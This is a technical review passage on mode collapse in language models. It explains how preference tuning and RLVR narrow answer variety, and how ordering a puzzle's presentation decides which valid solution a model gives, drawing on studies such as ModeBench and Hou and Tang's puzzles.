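The training data for current base models can also include instruction examples and chatbot replies. Fortier and colleagues found that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge than the other two base models, and suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more instruction-like text. Some of the preferences in today's base models could therefore have come from earlier assistants. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompts to a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common.

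## What does post-training add?

Post-trained models usually give their most common answers more often than base models do. Preference tuning largely rewards replies that people like, and a short calculation shows how this can turn a mild preference into a strong default.

### How a reward can exaggerate a preference

Developers want the tuned model, π, to write replies y that earn a high reward r(y), but they also want it to stay close to the model it started from, the reference model π_ref. A common objective is therefore to maximise

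$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the second term penalises any mismatch between the two models and β sets the strength of the penalty. The mismatch is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's replies. Writing it out and combining the two terms gives

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

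The mismatch is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model. It multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Replies with equal rewards get the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities does not change.

Now suppose that raters also favour text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model this typicality bias as a bonus of α log π_ref, which is larger for replies that the reference model makes more probable. If r_true is the reward for real quality, substituting r = r_true + α log π_ref into the formula gives

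$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Any α above zero makes the exponent greater than 1, which increases the lead of the most likely replies. Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the reference model, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of answers (order 2) falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

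The formula applies to complete replies, and one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose two algorithms each have a probability of 50%, but the model always writes the first one way and writes the second in ten equally likely ways. With an exponent of 3, the first algorithm's share rises to 99%. A solution with a standard textbook form may therefore gain an advantage over one that programmers write in many ways.

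### Do raters favour typical answers?

To look for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the reply rated more helpful tended to be the one to which a base model gave a higher probability. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07.

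However, correctness is only one part of quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more probable and more useful than a muddled one, so some of this "bias" could be good judgement. That part would still sharpen the distribution, but removing it from the ratings would make the replies worse. The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula to predict the amount of sharpening, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply.

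Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of Tülu 3 70B's poems over the course of its training. Their diversity score (one minus the average cosine similarity, as a percentage) was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning with DPO. Preference tuning roughly halved the remaining variety, as typicality bias would predict. But supervised fine-tuning, which uses no ratings, had already caused 71% of the total loss. Typicality bias could have affected that stage only indirectly, through the fine-tuning data, much of which came from models that had already gone through preference tuning.

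Post-training can leave a model with an extreme preference for one option. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), instruction-tuned models that were supposed to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the raw scores of the options differed by more than 14, which makes one option over a million times as likely as another. Even at a temperature of 2, the ratio would be about 1,100 to 1, so a user could not remove the preference by raising the temperature.

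### Collapse without a typicality bias

Typicality bias isn't necessary for collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and look at the ratio between two replies:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Developers often set β very low. At β = 0.001, if one reply's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, perfect training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two good replies exactly the same score, so perfect training would leave almost all the probability on the top-scoring reply. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argued that maximising reward with no penalty makes a model's distribution collapse.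 A very weak penalty has nearly the same effect.

For RLVR, by contrast, the formula predicts that the ratios between correct answers will stay the same whatever the value of β, because every correct answer typically earns the same reward. If a model writes the Fibonacci loop 80 times as often as the matrix program, perfect training would preserve that ratio, so it would neither create nor correct the default.

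In practice, RLVR can make the default stronger. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the standard runs, across several penalty strengths, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

The formula describes where perfect training would end, but real training depends on the answers that a model happens to produce along the way. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a feedback loop in which common answers receive more practice and so become more common. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the average adjustment to an answer's raw score is proportional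 to

$$p\,(r - \bar r),$$

where p is the answer's probability and r̄ is the model's average reward, here 0.6. The adjustment is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for B. A's lead grows even though B is just as good.

Rare answers can also disappear by chance. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem in each round, an answer with a probability of 2% is missing from 72% of rounds. In those rounds, training reinforces the common answers but not the rare one.

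A penalty for diverging from the reference model works against this loop but does not remove it, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues. Some developers, including those of Olmo 3, now omit the penalty. Without it, any mixture of correct answers earns the maximum reward, so the objective does not determine which mixture the model ends up with.

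The loop strengthens whatever lead an answer has, whether it came from training text or chance. It could therefore make each model more repetitive without making different models more alike. d'Aliberti and colleagues did find that models often settled on different solutions, so two models' combined answers covered more solutions than either model's alone.

### Counting correct solutions before and after RLVR

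D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to measure this narrowing without embeddings. It is a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, and it covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, algebra, choosing ingredients under constraints, and Python programming. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. They measure variety as 1 minus the collision probability, which is the chance that two correct answers are the same solution.

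When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three reinforcement learning methods on each of the five kinds of problem, variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. Afterwards, the number was as low as 22. However, two Python programs counted as different if they returned different valid values, so this result measures variety in outputs, not in algorithms.

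The researchers also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All seven had an effective number of solutions below 1.5, on problems with up to 355 known solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered some of the Python problems 512 times each and typically found between one and four solutions, less than 2% of those available. These models have gone through every stage of post-training, so we can't attribute their narrow range of answers to RLVR alone.

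### Which stage removes the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" was trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning or preference tuning. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety with embeddings of the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

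| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full versions end up with about the same variety but lose it at different stages, most likely because of their fine-tuning data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two models, while Instruct's examples came from a broader range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, so this second round raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not always reduce variety.

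Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether the habit of reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. They made the Think models skip their reasoning, and variety did not recover on any group of tasks. Accuracy did fall, by 32 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The narrowing is therefore a property of the trained model and not of the reasoning format. (Parikh's finding that reasoning makes answers more conventional concerns agreement with other models, which can change while variety within a model stays the same.)

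Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, only 38% of the loss remained among correct programs. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained after the same correction. The total losses therefore overstate how much narrower a model's valid programs become. They also make RL-Zero look better than it is, because it kept 93% of the variety but solved only 49–61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

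The trade-off is clearer in creative writing, which has no wrong answers of this kind. The Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons. The Think model's stories had less varied content than the base model's but more varied word sequences, so a measure based on wording would have shown an increase in variety.

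RL-Zero's small loss seems to conflict with ModeBench, where RLVR narrowed answers in almost every test. The difference may come from what the models were trained on. The ModeBench models were trained on the same 384 problems eight times, then tested on new problems of the same kind. Each RL-Zero model was trained on about 105,000 prompts, and many of the 15 test tasks, such as summarising news, had little to do with them. For Instruct, however, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the school maths problems. RLVR may therefore narrow a model's answers mainly on the kinds of problem it was trained on, which for current models include a great deal of programming.

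*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the fine-tuning data matters. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 at several sizes. Stories became more varied with model size in the base versions but less varied in the instruction-tuned ones. In the paper's own training runs, variety fell as a model matched its fine-tuning data more closely, and fell further with more fine-tuning examples. The paper suggests that larger models lose more variety because they are better at learning the narrow range of content in the examples.

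### Where did the lighthouse keeper come from?

When asked to write a story, current models often include a lighthouse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five short prompts such as "Write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words they had identified as unusually frequent. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

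They then searched for the same words in published novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, whose 7B reasoning version was one of the four models. The table shows how often some of the words occur per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
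| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The 11 words include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor", so even fewer stories were about Elias or a lighthouse.

Hamilton and Mimno located stories that could have taught the model the pattern, but did not retrain it without them, and they conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain why the pattern dominates. Their evidence is therefore weaker than *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) implies when it describes the study as an attribution of the pattern to its source documents. The rising share across stages suggests that preference tuning favoured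 such stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred reply in each DPO pair. If the rejected replies used the same words just as often, the pairs would not have trained the model to favour those words.

The names are still hard to reconcile with Fortier and colleagues' view that post-training only reveals and amplifies what pretraining taught. Elara is about 90 times as frequent in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as frequent, so pretraining may explain the setting better than it explains the name. But overall frequency can't settle the question, because a base model might already favour Elara in text that looks like an assistant's story. Sampling stories from the Olmo 3 base model after an assistant-like opening would help test whether it does.

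Under the sharpening formula, post-training can also create a default from an answer that the base model already gives, but rarely. Suppose 4% of a reference model's stories are set in a lighthouse. Their odds are 1 to 24, so to reach half of all stories they need a reward advantage of β ln 24, or about 3.2β. If β is 0.1, the advantage is only 0.32.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that such an advantage might come from later training. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult content, and later training may teach a model to avoid both. A harmless story about a lighthouse keeper would then become more likely because the model avoids these more common stories. They did not test this idea, but it would explain how a small minority of the examples could have such a large effect.

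### Can post-training make other answers harder to reach?

A strong default is less of a problem if users can get a different answer by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also makes it harder to get that different answer. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that express opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side.

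Early in training, the models began to choose the side favored in training on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. DPO and reinforcement learning from human preferences had similar effects, which grew as the penalty for diverging from the base model weakened.

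When Dierking and colleagues asked which option expressed the requested value, the models usually failed on the same questions where they failed to follow the instruction, so they mostly weren't refusing it. Some models that could no longer pick the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words, though longer training weakened this ability too. Fine-tuning the models only to recognise which option matched which value restored much of their ability to follow instructions and mostly left the default unchanged.

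This training concerned values and, unlike commercial post-training, was deliberately one-sided. But it offers one possible explanation for Jangra and Muresan's finding that most programs did not use a less common algorithmic approach even when the prompt named it. The models may have learned the approach in pretraining and still failed to use it.

### Changing the training to restore variety

Comparing a model before and after a training stage does not show which part of the stage caused a change. Several teams have tested for the cause more directly by altering part of the training and measuring whether variety came back.

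Springer and colleagues separated two things that supervised fine-tuning teaches: what to write about and how to write it. They pretrained models on documents that began with short annotations, such as the topic and the people involved. The fine-tuning examples also had annotations, but they did not train the models to predict them. The models therefore learned how to write a good reply on a given topic without learning which topics were common in the examples. Given a prompt, they wrote an annotation and then a reply to match.

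With 2.5 billion parameters, this model closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Springer and colleagues report that it also matched the quality of ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the narrow content of fine-tuning examples causes much of the loss of variety. The method requires developers to annotate the pretraining text, so they can't apply it to a model that already exists.

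d'Aliberti and colleagues tried to break the feedback loop in RLVR with a method called replay. It stores each new correct solution the model finds to a training problem, then trains the model equally on all the stored solutions, however often the model finds each one. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best version produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions as a standard method, and the probability of solving a problem within eight attempts rose by 90%.

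That comparison changed the reward method as well as adding replay. A cleaner test compared practicing each solution equally with practicing each in proportion to how often the model had found it. Equal practice gave more variety, most clearly on three of the five kinds of problem, with no overall loss of accuracy. This supports the feedback explanation, although only in small models. Replay also can't preserve a solution that the model never finds.

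A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model also preserved variety, but it usually lowered accuracy. On Python and the ingredient problems, however, the penalty worked better than replay because the starting model's answers were already so varied.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead changed the reward itself, giving good answers a bonus for being rare in the reference model. This amounts to setting α to −β in the sharpening formula. The exponent becomes 0, so all answers above a chosen quality threshold become equally likely, whether or not an even spread suits the task. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. The gain was smaller when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts. The better of two versions averaged 4.6 distinct answers, compared with 4.0 under a standard method, and scored higher for quality on new prompts.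 Embedding diversity was no higher than under the standard method and lower than before training.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which adds variety that a user can switch on. During training, Qwen3-8B answers each prompt in six numbered roles ("You are role 3", for example). An answer receives a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without this condition, the model could earn the bonus by writing irrelevant text or switching languages.

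The model trained with MoDA named 40 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, compared with 18 for the original model. Its embedding diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest competing method, a form of DPO that favours unusual but good replies. The embedding score somewhat overstates MoDA's advantage because the training directly rewards embedding distance, but the count of shades does not have this problem. The trained model also scored an average of 10.3 percentage points higher than the original on seven general tests, so the added variety did not reduce its ability. The training also rewarded quality, which could explain the higher scores.

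MoDA is designed to return to the model's standard behaviour when the prompt leaves out the role. Users can therefore avoid that behaviour by including the role, but MoDA doesn't change the default itself.

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune on more varied examples. Skobelev and colleagues did this with human solutions to programming problems from the CodeNet collection. Before fine-tuning, their four small instruction-tuned models had collision ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were too repetitive and others were too varied. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. The same happened with survey answers, where three of the four models started between 1.6 and 2.9.

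A model can be too varied because it spreads probability over programs that people would rarely write. If 90% of programmers use one algorithm and 10% use another, two randomly chosen programs use the same algorithm 82% of the time. If a model chooses evenly among five algorithms, two of its programs match only 20% of the time, which is 0.24 times the rate for programmers. Learning from human programs would make this model both more repetitive and more like people.

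Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability between a model and its target can't exceed the square root of the mismatch between them:

$$|C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{target}}| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})}.$$

So a model that matches human programs closely enough must also match their variety. This guarantee is weak for whole programs, because a mismatch of 0.005 per token adds up to 1 over 200 tokens, and the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. The experiment is stronger evidence, since all four models improved. But it only covers programs that parse, which is a much lower bar than passing tests, so it doesn't show that programs stayed equally correct when variety was added or removed.

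## Can the way a problem is presented decide the answer?

Retraining a model can change its default answer, and so can rearranging the problem without changing the model. Hou and Tang studied the effect of rearranging with logic puzzles whose correct solutions are all known.

In Hou and Tang's 72 symbolic puzzles, the solver matches five entities, E1 to E5, with five values, V1 to V5, using each value once. A list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leaves two, four or six valid assignments. The other puzzles come from ZebraLogic, a collection of puzzles about who lives in which house. These originally had one solution each, but Hou and Tang removed clues from 48 of them, leaving two, three or four solutions.

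The researchers sent every puzzle 32 times to three open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and gpt-oss-20b) and ran some of the tests on the larger gpt-oss-120b.

| Puzzles | Default's share of valid answers | Share expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Symbolic, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| ZebraLogic, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

Any two of the three main models had the same default on 63–81% of the symbolic puzzles and 66–77% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen at random, the two would have agreed on about 30% of the symbolic puzzles and 39% of the ZebraLogic puzzles.

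### Can models produce the answers they rarely give?

A model might repeat one solution because it can't find the others. To test this, Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution and asked again. On the symbolic puzzles, the models then gave that solution 95–100% of the time on average, even when they had rarely given it without the added facts. For example, on puzzles with six solutions, the one that comes last in name order made up only 4–10% of answers without the added facts. On ZebraLogic, the models succeeded less often, 77–100% of the time, but they found other solutions about as often as their defaults.

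When an earlier answer stayed in the conversation, Olmo repeated it 15 points more often if it was the model's most likely answer and 33 points more often if it was a less likely one. But Olmo's success at producing the other solutions when the facts pointed to them changed by less than one point.

The models' narrow answers therefore don't mean that they can't produce the other solutions. But the added facts make the puzzle easier. One extra fact was enough to single out 197 of the 288 symbolic solutions, and the rest needed two or three. The test doesn't show that a model considered those solutions when it answered freely, or that it could have found them without help. The added facts may also be why recoverability looks so much better here than in programming contests, where the prompt named a rarer approach but supplied no part of the solution.

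### Two searches, two answers

Hou and Tang propose that the models behave as if they search for a solution in a fixed order and report the first one they complete. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must give talks at 1, 2 and 3 o'clock, one at each time, and Cara can't speak at 3. Four timetables are valid.

A search in name order first puts Ann at 1 o'clock and Ben at 2. That leaves only 3 for Cara, which isn't allowed, so the search backs up, moves Ben to 3 and puts Cara at 2.

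A search that starts with the person who has the fewest possible times begins with Cara, who has two while the others have three. It puts Cara at 1, Ann at 2 and Ben at 3, and never has to undo a choice. Constraint-solving software has long used versions of this rule because it tends to reveal dead ends early.

The result also depends on the order in which the search tries the times:

| Search | Tries 1, 2, 3 | Tries 3, 2, 1 |
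|---|---|---|
| Name order | Ann 1, Ben 3, Cara 2 | Ann 3, Ben 2, Cara 1 |
| Fewest candidates first | Ann 2, Ben 3, Cara 1 | Ann 3, Ben 1, Cara 2 |

Each of the four valid timetables comes first under one combination, although the problem is the same throughout.

Hou and Tang compared eight search rules using earlier data and found that the "fewest candidates first" rule fitted every model best. They then drew 48 new puzzles, presented each in four ways, and recorded the rules' predictions before running the models. The test was not entirely new, since 28 of the puzzles had the same underlying structure as earlier ones. Where "fewest candidates first" and "name order" predicted different solutions, 42–48% of the three main models' answers matched "fewest candidates first" and 11–16% matched "name order", a difference of 26–37 percentage points. The difference for gpt-oss-120b was 40 points.

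The "fewest candidates first" rule also correctly predicted the three models' defaults in 63–69% of all 192 presentations. Name order was correct in 19–25%, about the same as guessing (21%).

The eight rules leave many individual answers unexplained. When Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of these rules and random choice to the answers, random choice received a weight of 28% for Olmo, 47% for Qwen and 48% for gpt-oss-20b. The random part includes anything the eight rules miss, so these weights don't show how often the models chose at random.

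A model could also give the same answers as the successful rule by simply starting with the entity that the facts mention most. Each fact removes one candidate, so the most-mentioned entity is also the one with the fewest candidates. In the timetable, Cara is the only person with a restriction, so both rules start with her.

In all three models, the first guess in the written reasoning seems to affect which solution the model settles on. Hou and Tang found the first point where a model tried out an assignment ("Suppose E4 = V2"), cut the reasoning shortly before and after it, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. The share of continuations that ended in the original solution was 11–44 percentage points higher from the later cut. The first guess matched the search rule in 18 of 23 Olmo responses, but in only 13 of 24 from Qwen and 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b.

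### Reversing the order

A stronger test is to change the order and see whether the answer changes with it. Hou and Tang replaced V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, which have no natural order, and listed them in one order or its reverse. Reversing the list raised the share of answers that matched the solution predicted for the new order by 38–42 percentage points. Reversing only the order in which the facts mentioned the words had an effect of 4–7 points. The search explanation predicts this difference, because a search must satisfy every fact regardless of where it appears, but tries the values in the order listed. On ZebraLogic, reversing the listed values had an effect of 33–41 points.

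The models also followed a search order that the prompt spelled out. When the prompt specified the order of both entities and values, the share of answers matching the solution that this search reaches first rose by 39–72 percentage points on the symbolic puzzles. A similar instruction raised it by 27–54 points on ZebraLogic. However, ZebraLogic can't show which search the models use by default, because three plausible searches reach the same solution on 41 of the 48 puzzles.

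Hou and Tang also compared three training stages of Olmo 3 7B Think. The default's average share was 64% after supervised fine-tuning, 70% after DPO and still 70% after RLVR. The increase at DPO may not come from training, because the system prompt changed at the same stage. The lack of change after RLVR contrasts with the narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues found. However, that group tested models on the kinds of problem used to train them, while Hou and Tang tested a general-purpose model on their own puzzles. Hou and Tang did not test a base model, so it is unknown whether the sensitivity to order begins in pretraining.

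### Varying the order to vary the answers

If a model returns the first solution it finds, giving it a different order each time should produce different answers. Hou and Tang tested this in two ways. In the first, randomised presentation, they shuffled the facts and randomly relabelled the values for each request, then translated the answers back. (On ZebraLogic, they shuffled the clues and the lists of values.) In the second, they left the puzzle unchanged and added a random search order to the prompt.

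The table shows the change in breadth, which is the effective number of solutions as a percentage of all valid ones.

| Change to the request | Symbolic puzzles | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised presentation | +28 to +39 points | +13 to +26 points |
| Random search order | +26 to +42 points | +11 to +24 points |
| Instruction to choose a solution at random | −2 to +2 points | +1 to +5 points |
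| Temperature raised by 0.25 | +2 to +9 points | up to +9 points |

On puzzles with six solutions, randomised presentation raised Qwen's breadth from 41% to 77%, equivalent to using 4.6 solutions equally often instead of 2.5. The share of valid answers fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 97.0%. The largest average drop in that share with either method was 4 points, for Qwen on ZebraLogic.

Raising the temperature by 0.25 lowered Olmo's validity on ZebraLogic by almost 9 points, and raising it by 0.5 left Olmo and gpt-oss-20b with almost no valid answers on the symbolic puzzles. Asking the models to list every solution and then pick one at random raised breadth by 20 points or more for Olmo and gpt-oss-20b, but it lowered Qwen's breadth by 10 points and Olmo's validity by 20 points.

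The instruction to choose at random probably failed because it left the order of presentation unchanged, so the same search still reached the same solution first. Shuffling works even if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. It also made ZebraLogic outputs only 2–6% longer, while specifying a search order made them 14–72% longer.

The ZebraLogic results need some caution because Hou and Tang's original software failed to read many of the grids that models wrote when following a random search order, which made Qwen's validity appear to fall sharply. They corrected the software and settled on that version before running the main comparisons again.

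Even in the new runs, randomised presentation produced 12–15 points less breadth on ZebraLogic than the search rules predicted. Memorisation does not explain the remaining repetition. The published solutions were still valid after the clues were removed, but in the original runs the models gave them about as often as the search rules predicted.

### People and models on the same puzzles

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared three commercial models with people. The main set had 100 puzzles of five kinds, and each puzzle had three to eight solutions. In the arithmetic puzzles, for example, the task was to make 24 from four numbers, and in the Sudoku puzzles it was to find one legal place for a given digit. Each of 104 people tried every puzzle, and each model answered every puzzle 100 times.

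The table shows the average entropy of the correct answers, scaled so that 0 means they all use the same solution and 1 means they are spread evenly across different solutions.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Placing rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
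| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

People's answers were more varied than the models' on every kind of puzzle, although Gemini came close on arithmetic. As in the contest comparison, the human scores pool many individuals. Pairs of models had the same most common answer on 54–68% of puzzles, while each model matched people's most common answer on 43%.

In an experiment with 417 other people, the researchers showed Minesweeper and Sudoku boards in mirror image. They matched each cell to its original position and measured how much the distribution of answers had changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). The average change was 0.21 for people, 0.68 for Gemini, 0.80 for Claude and 0.92 for GPT. Mirroring a board doesn't change its logic, so the models' choices must have depended heavily on where cells appeared.

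This would happen if a model scanned the board from the top and reported the first valid cell. On Minesweeper, flipping the board top to bottom changed the models' answers more than flipping it left to right (0.66–1.00 against 0.25–0.52), as expected from row-by-row scanning. But on Sudoku, both flips changed nearly everything. People's answers changed little partly because they were already spread almost evenly, and flipping the board leaves an even spread unchanged.

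Visual emphasis also strongly affected the models' answers. The researchers outlined about half the valid cells in gold, along with an equal number of wrong ones. The models then chose outlined cells for nearly all their valid answers, while people shifted towards outlined cells much less. Reversing the four numbers in an arithmetic puzzle had little effect overall, so order doesn't matter equally in every task.

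Wang and colleagues ended their prompts for the models by asking for the first correct answer that came to mind. This may have encouraged the models to stop at the first solution they found, so the results are weaker evidence that models stop there by default. The prompts in Hou and Tang's main tests did not include this request.

### Neither a favourite answer nor an instruction

A preference for answers that are common in training text can't easily explain these results. The symbolic puzzles use labels with no useful associations. A model that favored one of the arbitrary words would have kept choosing it when the list was reversed, but the answers changed with the order. The ordinary prompts also contained no role, priority or other cue about which solution to prefer.

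Training probably still plays a part, because models may have learned from worked examples to start with the most restricted item. They would then have learned to prefer a way of solving the problem, and the order in the prompt would determine which answer it produces. Deleting a cue can't remove this kind of convergence, since every written problem has to present its parts in some order.

### Could order decide a program or a design?

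Hou and Tang's explanation is untested on open-ended code and design. The nearest evidence comes from prompts that list the options. In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) asked two small GPT-5.4 models to call one of two software tools with identical descriptions. They chose the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of 72 points. For the smaller model, the gap vanished when a limit on region or language ruled out one tool. But when the unsuitable tool had a numerical limit that was too low and a description that praised it, the same model strongly favoured whichever tool came second. Order can therefore matter even when only one choice is valid. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool even when both descriptions were neutral, picking the first only 21% of the time.

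Presentation may also affect whole programs. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) gives an example in which a model solved a scheduling problem with a priority queue (a structure that always returns the most urgent item), but wrote a differently structured program after a change to the prompt that left the problem the same. With only one example, the difference could be ordinary variation between samples. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, shuffle the objects and goals in a prompt to get several versions of a program at temperature 0. But all the versions implement the same written strategy, so this method doesn't test whether order changes the choice of algorithm.

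Many coding requests don't list options. Someone who asks for a Fibonacci function, for example, doesn't name the five algorithms. A model could still consider them one by one and use the first that works, but their order would then come from training. That would make the search explanation hard to distinguish from a learned preference for the loop.

Order seems more likely to matter in larger tasks, where one decision limits the next. A model that chooses a web framework first may then choose the component library that usually goes with it, as Fable 5 did when it used shadcn/ui for a Next.js site and Mantine for another project. If the brief began with the visual style instead, the model might choose the library first and then a different framework. A model might also arrange a page's sections in the order the designer listed them simply because it works through the list from the top.

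## How do instructions and context make answers converge?

Reordering a puzzle can change a model's answer without adding anything to the prompt. Most prompts also include more than the task, such as a role, a priority, an example or a required format. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "prompt constraint" for any instruction that restricts or shapes the output beyond the core task. These additions can rule out answers, change the odds among the remaining ones, or give the model something to copy. A shared system prompt can have any of these effects on many users' answers at once.

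### Four ways a prompt can narrow answers

An instruction that rules answers out leaves fewer to choose from. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) puts this formally: as constraints accumulate, the set of valid responses shrinks. If a model obeyed an instruction and otherwise kept its preferences, the share q of each remaining answer w would become

$$q'(w) = \frac{q(w)}{\sum_{v \in V'} q(v)},$$

where V′ is the set of answers that are still valid. Suppose a model gives three programs 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a memory limit rules out the first. The other two should rise to 60% and 40%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. A ban on the usual answer would work the same way if it changed nothing else.

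A cue can also change that ratio while every answer stays valid. For a model that matched its training text perfectly, Bayes' rule describes the change:

$$P(w \mid \text{task}, \text{cue}) \propto P(w \mid \text{task}) \; P(\text{cue} \mid \text{task}, w).$$

The last factor is how often the cue accompanies answer w. Suppose the Fibonacci loop is 80 times as common as matrix exponentiation, but the word "professor" is 100 times as likely to appear alongside matrix exponentiation as alongside the loop. With "professor" in the prompt, matrix exponentiation becomes slightly more likely than the loop, at odds of 100 to 80. A cue can make answers more uniform, make them more varied, or replace one default with another, depending on which answers it favours.

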